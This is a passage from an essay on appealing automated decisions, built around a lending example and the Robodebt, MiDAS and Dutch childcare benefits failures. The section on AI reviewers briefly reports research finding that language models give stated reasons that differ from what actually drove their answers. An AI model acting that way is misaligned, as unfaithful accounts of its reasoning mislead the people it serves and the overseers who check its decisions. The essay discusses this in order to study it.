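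Ana need not wait for the lender to settle this. It owes her a corrected decision whichever employee was at fault.

### Could a second AI system hear the appeal?

The law often forbids leaving a review to software alone, even if software might seem a better reviewer than people who are slow, biased and afraid of their managers. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act both require a person's involvement, and a Californian business that relies on the appeal option must designate a human reviewer, as National Law Review explains. But US credit law requires no appeal, so a lender there could let software decide any appeal it offers.

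A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses what makes human intervention legitimate, and whether a person's presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic and corrects little. The answer matters for AI reviewers. A system that corrected more mistakes than a tired officer would be an improvement if review exists to correct mistakes. But if review also exists so that somebody answers to Ana, software alone cannot be enough.

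Software has advantages over human reviewers in correcting mistakes. It could read six years of bank statements in moments, and a lender could test it on thousands of planted errors, which would exhaust a person. But direct comparisons of AI and human reviewers on real appeals are hard to find, and research published in 2025 and 2026 on language models gives two reasons for caution.

Different models can share a fault. Most of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested on hiring favoured women, so a man rejected by one model might have his appeal heard by another with the same preference. The second model's agreement would look like confirmation but prove very little. Similarly, if Ana's record includes her namesake's missed payment, any model that reads it will start from the same error.

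The other concerns the reasons an AI reviewer would give. Anthropic's 2025 hint tests and Luo and colleagues' 2026 work both found that a model's stated reasons can differ from what influenced its answer. A fluent reply that discusses Ana's evidence therefore wouldn't show that the evidence had affected the result. The lender would have to test this, for example by running the appeal again without her bank statements.

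An AI reviewer could be acceptable as a first stage if it met demanding conditions. It would need Ana's new evidence and, where possible, the original records instead of the lender's copy. It should not receive the first system's score before completing its own assessment. The lender should measure how many planted errors the reviewer catches, both overall and for different groups of applicants, and a named manager should answer for its performance. Any applicant dissatisfied with the result should be able to reach a person with the power to grant the loan.

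The safest version would let the software grant appeals but never reject them. In the earlier example, 480 of the 2,000 AI-assisted appeals came from people who deserved the loan. Suppose the software grants 300 of those and 40 of the other 1,520, and passes the remaining 1,660 to staff. At $20 a review, the lender pays $33,200 instead of $40,000, which saves 17 per cent before counting the cost of the software and any bad loans among the 40. The saving is small because most appeals are weak and staff must still read nearly all of those. If the software could also reject appeals, the lender would save nearly the whole $40,000, but the 180 deserving applicants it missed would get no human review unless they knew to ask for one.

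## How can complaints and appeals correct the system itself?

A successful appeal corrects one decision. Suppose a reviewer removes the other person's missed payment from Ana's file and grants her the loan. If the error occurred because the lender's software matches credit records only by name and date of birth, the software will make the same mistake again. Each person affected will see one odd entry and probably take it for a clerical error, and a reviewer who hears the appeals one at a time may do the same.

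Unlike a careless loan officer, whose mistakes vary from day to day, a faulty rule repeats the same mistake in every case it applies to. One complaint can therefore be enough to find all the other victims, if the deployer looks for them. In three well-known public failures, officials received many complaints but took years to act on them.

### Robodebt: an average mistaken for a fact

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the government looked for past overpayments by dividing people's income over a longer period, often a year, evenly across the fortnights. For example, someone might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, lose the job, and then claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their average over the year would be 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the calculation would show 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in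 each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and they would appear to owe money.

The automated scheme known as Robodebt did not use an opaque model. It raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026) in *Australian Social Services Scandals*. At its peak, it raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as officials had previously raised in a year.

People could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. But the scheme directed them to a website instead of an official, and they had to disprove the debt themselves. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people could have to find very old payslips. At one stage, phone numbers were deliberately left off the notices. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

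Those few cases should have been enough to stop the averaging. Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and ruled the same way four more times that year, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts. Hearings at that level were private. The department avoided appealing to the next level, where the rulings would have become public, and kept averaging. The official who ran its internal reviews later admitted to never reading a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

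APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. By then Deanna Amato had challenged her debt in the Federal Court with Victoria Legal Aid's help, and the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. A class action followed. Carney puts the initial cost of repaying and cancelling debts at 1.751 billion Australian dollars, and a further settlement in 2025 cost 548.5 million. No settlement could make up for all of the harm, and the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

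### MiDAS: silence counted as fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's figures differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, MiDAS classified the case as deliberate fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also denied giving false information intentionally.

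The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account after she had stopped claiming benefits. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 and pay a penalty of $28,380.

MiDAS also made much the same averaging mistake as Robodebt. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported on cases in which staff had played some part. Among these cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter in 72 per cent of the fraud findings it reversed.

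Claimants had generous formal rights of appeal. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) lists a fresh decision by the agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a rehearing, an appeal commission and finally the state courts. But claimants had only 30 days to start, and many found out about the accusation only after the deadline. They received two different notices with the same title and form number. Neither notice explained why the agency thought they had acted deliberately, or mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

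Appealing on time did not always help either. Grant Bauserman protested promptly after the agency demanded $19,910 in December 2014. The agency seized his tax refund the following June and did not declare its findings void until September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015.

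The agency's own staff got the automatic findings stopped. They told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had it switched off in August 2015, according to a 2021 ruling in the Cahoo case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. An agency lawyer testified that he had earlier recommended changing the fraud rules and that nobody had listened. In November 2015, the US Labor Department formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

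### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an opaque model and a simple rule together caused harm. The tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 to 2019, it chose which applications to check using a self-learning model, and one of its features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who checked a flagged application received no information about why the model had flagged it.

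The rule that ruined families was much easier to understand. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the fees, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and was 300 euros short could owe all 10,000. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000.

Parents could object and go to court, but many never learned which document was missing, and some received files with much of the text blacked out. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also held that the law required full repayment. Even a properly made appeal could fail because the judges accepted the rule that was causing the harm.

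The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but only further work by a lawyer, several journalists and members of parliament exposed how many others were affected. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

### A loop from complaint to repair

An organisation that wants complaints to correct its rules has to plan for this before the complaints arrive. At Ana's lender, the procedure could work like this:

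1. Staff log each complaint with the version of the model and rules that made the decision, the source of the data, and the result of any appeal. If complaints rise after an update, the log will show it.
2. They group complaints by cause. "Customer disputes refusal" is of little use as a label for Ana's letter, whereas "payment belongs to someone else" points to the matching rule.
3. The lender decides in advance how many complaints will trigger an investigation. If it normally gets two of this kind a month, chance alone would produce six or more in a month only about once in five years, so six would be a reasonable trigger.
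4. Engineers trace the cause and correct the rule, for example by also comparing past addresses before they match a record to an applicant.
5. The lender applies the corrected rule to every refusal since the fault began. It writes to everyone who would now pass, whether or not they complained.
6. It publishes the number of complaints by cause, what it changed, and how many old decisions it reversed.

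A numerical trigger is unsuitable for some problems. A fault that affects only people with a rare kind of income might never produce six complaints in a month, so the lender should investigate sooner when the harm is severe. A single ruling that a rule is unlawful should be enough to start an investigation. Australia's department received five such rulings from one tribunal member in 2017.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called for a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, publication of those decisions, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. Better ways to report problems might also have helped in Michigan, where the staff noticed what was wrong.

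Australia has since made some of these changes. Carney reports that a new tribunal can no longer keep important first-level rulings from the public. Its leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers, department heads or an advisory council, and annual reports must include the referrals and the responses. But the tribunal can notice a pattern only if enough people appeal, and Carney considers individual cases far too weak a tool for fixing widespread problems.

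### Checking the decisions nobody appealed

Even a well-kept complaints log is a biased sample, because it includes only errors that people could see, reported by those who knew they could object and had the time to do it. Australia had another benefits error, unrelated to Robodebt, that lasted from 2004 to 2020. When a person's wages covered two benefit periods, officials assigned the money to the wrong days. This could cause a small overpayment or underpayment each fortnight, and payslips often did not show which days the wages were for, so hardly anyone could have complained about the error.

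The remedy is to re-check a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged. In the earlier example, Ana's lender refused 10,000 people, 200 appealed, and 680 of the other 9,800 deserved loans, though the lender doesn't know this. Suppose it re-examines 400 of the unappealed refusals, chosen at random, and finds 28 mistakes, or 7 per cent. The true rate is probably between 5 and 10 per cent, or roughly 500 to 1,000 people. At $20 a review, this costs $8,000 and gives the lender an estimate of its error rate that it couldn't get from any number of appeals.

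Michigan was more thorough, though only after a federal lawsuit. It re-checked every unappealed fraud finding from the MiDAS period. The percentages below come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the last column is derived from them.

| Who made the finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
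|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, and relying on them alone would have left about 44,000 mistaken findings of fraud in place. (The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.) Most of the people whose findings the state reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The second row also shows that human involvement may not prevent such mistakes. Staff could use the same rules as the software, and those rules treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

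Like an appeal, a re-check needs new evidence. In the Michigan cases that staff had helped to decide, 15 per cent of the reversals reported by May 2017 happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Reviewers also asked employers for weekly wage figures, but often struggled to get them.

### Do individual rights put the burden on the wrong people?

These figures support Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's argument in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is unlikely to be a complete remedy for the harm algorithms do. A person has to discover that the right exists, work out whether it applies, ask for the explanation, understand it and then act on it. Most people lack the time, money or expertise to do this, and the people worst harmed by a system often have the least of all three. The harm also often comes from how a system treats a whole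 group, which a member cannot see from an explanation of one decision.

Besides impact assessments, Edwards and Veale wanted outside certification and safeguards built in from the start. These duties apply whether or not anyone makes a request.

Robodebt is close to the worst case they had in mind. The scheme demanded old records from people living on benefits, and only one debt in every 2,000 reached the tribunal. Better explanations would have helped some of these people. A letter that explained the averaging in two sentences would have let many recipients see that they had not earned the averaged amount in those weeks. But each recipient would still have had to respond individually, and the department could still have ignored what it learned from the responses.

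But individual cases also produced much of the evidence against these systems. Carney could rule on averaging only because somebody appealed, and Amato's lawsuit won the concession that years of criticism had not. The US job discrimination agency's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, began with a woman who applied for a job and was immediately rejected. According to the agency's complaint, she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a later one, and the company offered her an interview. The agency could then examine the results for other applicants, and Stewart credits the pattern in those results with the $365,000 settlement in 2023.

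Edwards and Veale are therefore right that individual rights are a poor way to protect everyone, but abolishing them would be a mistake. An auditor may not think to test whether date of birth affects the outcome, but a 56-year-old applicant who is instantly rejected will wonder whether her age was the reason. Once one person has proved that a rule is wrong, the deployer should look for the other people it affected rather than wait for them to complain.

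### Acting together

A collective complaint spares most victims the work of bringing a case and shows an authority a pattern from the start. A recent example is the complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, which led to the Uber fine. In Stewart's collection of legal cases, public agencies and well-funded interest groups got access to evidence in all 85 of their completed cases, although they may have chosen stronger cases to bring.

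Collective lawsuits are slow and can leave out most of the people harmed. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency has acknowledged wrongly accusing about 40,000 people of fraud. The settlement covered only the roughly 3,000 people who had lost money without a chance to be heard, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings.

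In the Cahoo lawsuit, the court refused to let the claimants represent everyone affected, which left four people with individual claims. Few people had managed to use the appeal procedure, but it still helped protect the officials who ran it. The Sixth Circuit later held that two supervisors were immune, partly because the four claimants had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money.

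### Audits and public registers

Audits can find errors without waiting for anyone to complain. In August 2025, Australia's Ombudsman found that officials were unlawfully running a system that suspends jobseekers' payments when they miss appointments or other obligations. The consultancy Deloitte, which the government had asked to check the system, could not confirm that any part of it complied with the law. Carney describes one fault, again in a rule anyone could have understood, that put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefits. The law gave them 28 days from the first notice to get back in touch with their employment service, but the software started counting from the day they lost contact.

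The system had been running since 2019, so the audits came late. An audit result may also do little to help an individual. Stewart points out that a job applicant cannot overturn her rejection with a finding that a system disadvantages her group by 3 per cent on average. When an audit finds a fault, the deployer needs to follow it with the fifth step of the loop and reopen the cases that the fault affected.

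Public registers, in which organisations list the automated systems they use, cost less than audits but achieve less on their own. The Royal Commission wanted departments to explain their automation in plain language and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. Services Australia, which pays benefits, published a general statement on its use of automation in February 2025, but Carney notes that the formula that decides how much help an unemployed person gets to find work is still secret. If a register had included Robodebt's averaging rule, any welfare lawyer could have seen the mistake, which an accurate but vague entry such as "we use data matching to identify overpayments" would not have shown. Critics had identified serious problems by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years, so somebody must also have the power to suspend a rule when experts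 find it is faulty.

### Proof before use

A bad rule does the least harm if officials find it before they send anyone a letter. According to Carney, the Australian department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had steady fortnightly incomes. Officials could have calculated debts from averages for a few hundred people whose real earnings they knew, then compared them with the debts calculated from those real earnings. In Michigan, a pilot in which staff telephoned 200 people who had not answered the questionnaire would probably have shown that failing to answer was poor evidence of fraud.

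Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would require such work, including a written record of the assumptions behind a new scheme and a statement of whether it needs a change in the law. An Australian government policy in force since December 2025 also requires agencies to assess the risks of particular uses of AI. Carney finds its monitoring and enforcement "murky, to say the least". A policy on AI also probably wouldn't cover another scheme like Robodebt, since dividing a year's income by 26 isn't AI by most definitions. The duty to test should depend on how a decision can affect people, however simple the software is.

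Tests before launch have limits too. Ana's lender could prove that its formula predicts repayment well and then introduce the faulty matching rule in an update six months later, so it would need to test again after every significant change. The Dutch repayment rule would have passed a test of accuracy alone, because officials were applying the law as the highest court then understood it. Someone also had to ask whether it was reasonable to take 10,000 euros from a parent who was 300 euros short, a question thousands of parents had been raising in their objections.
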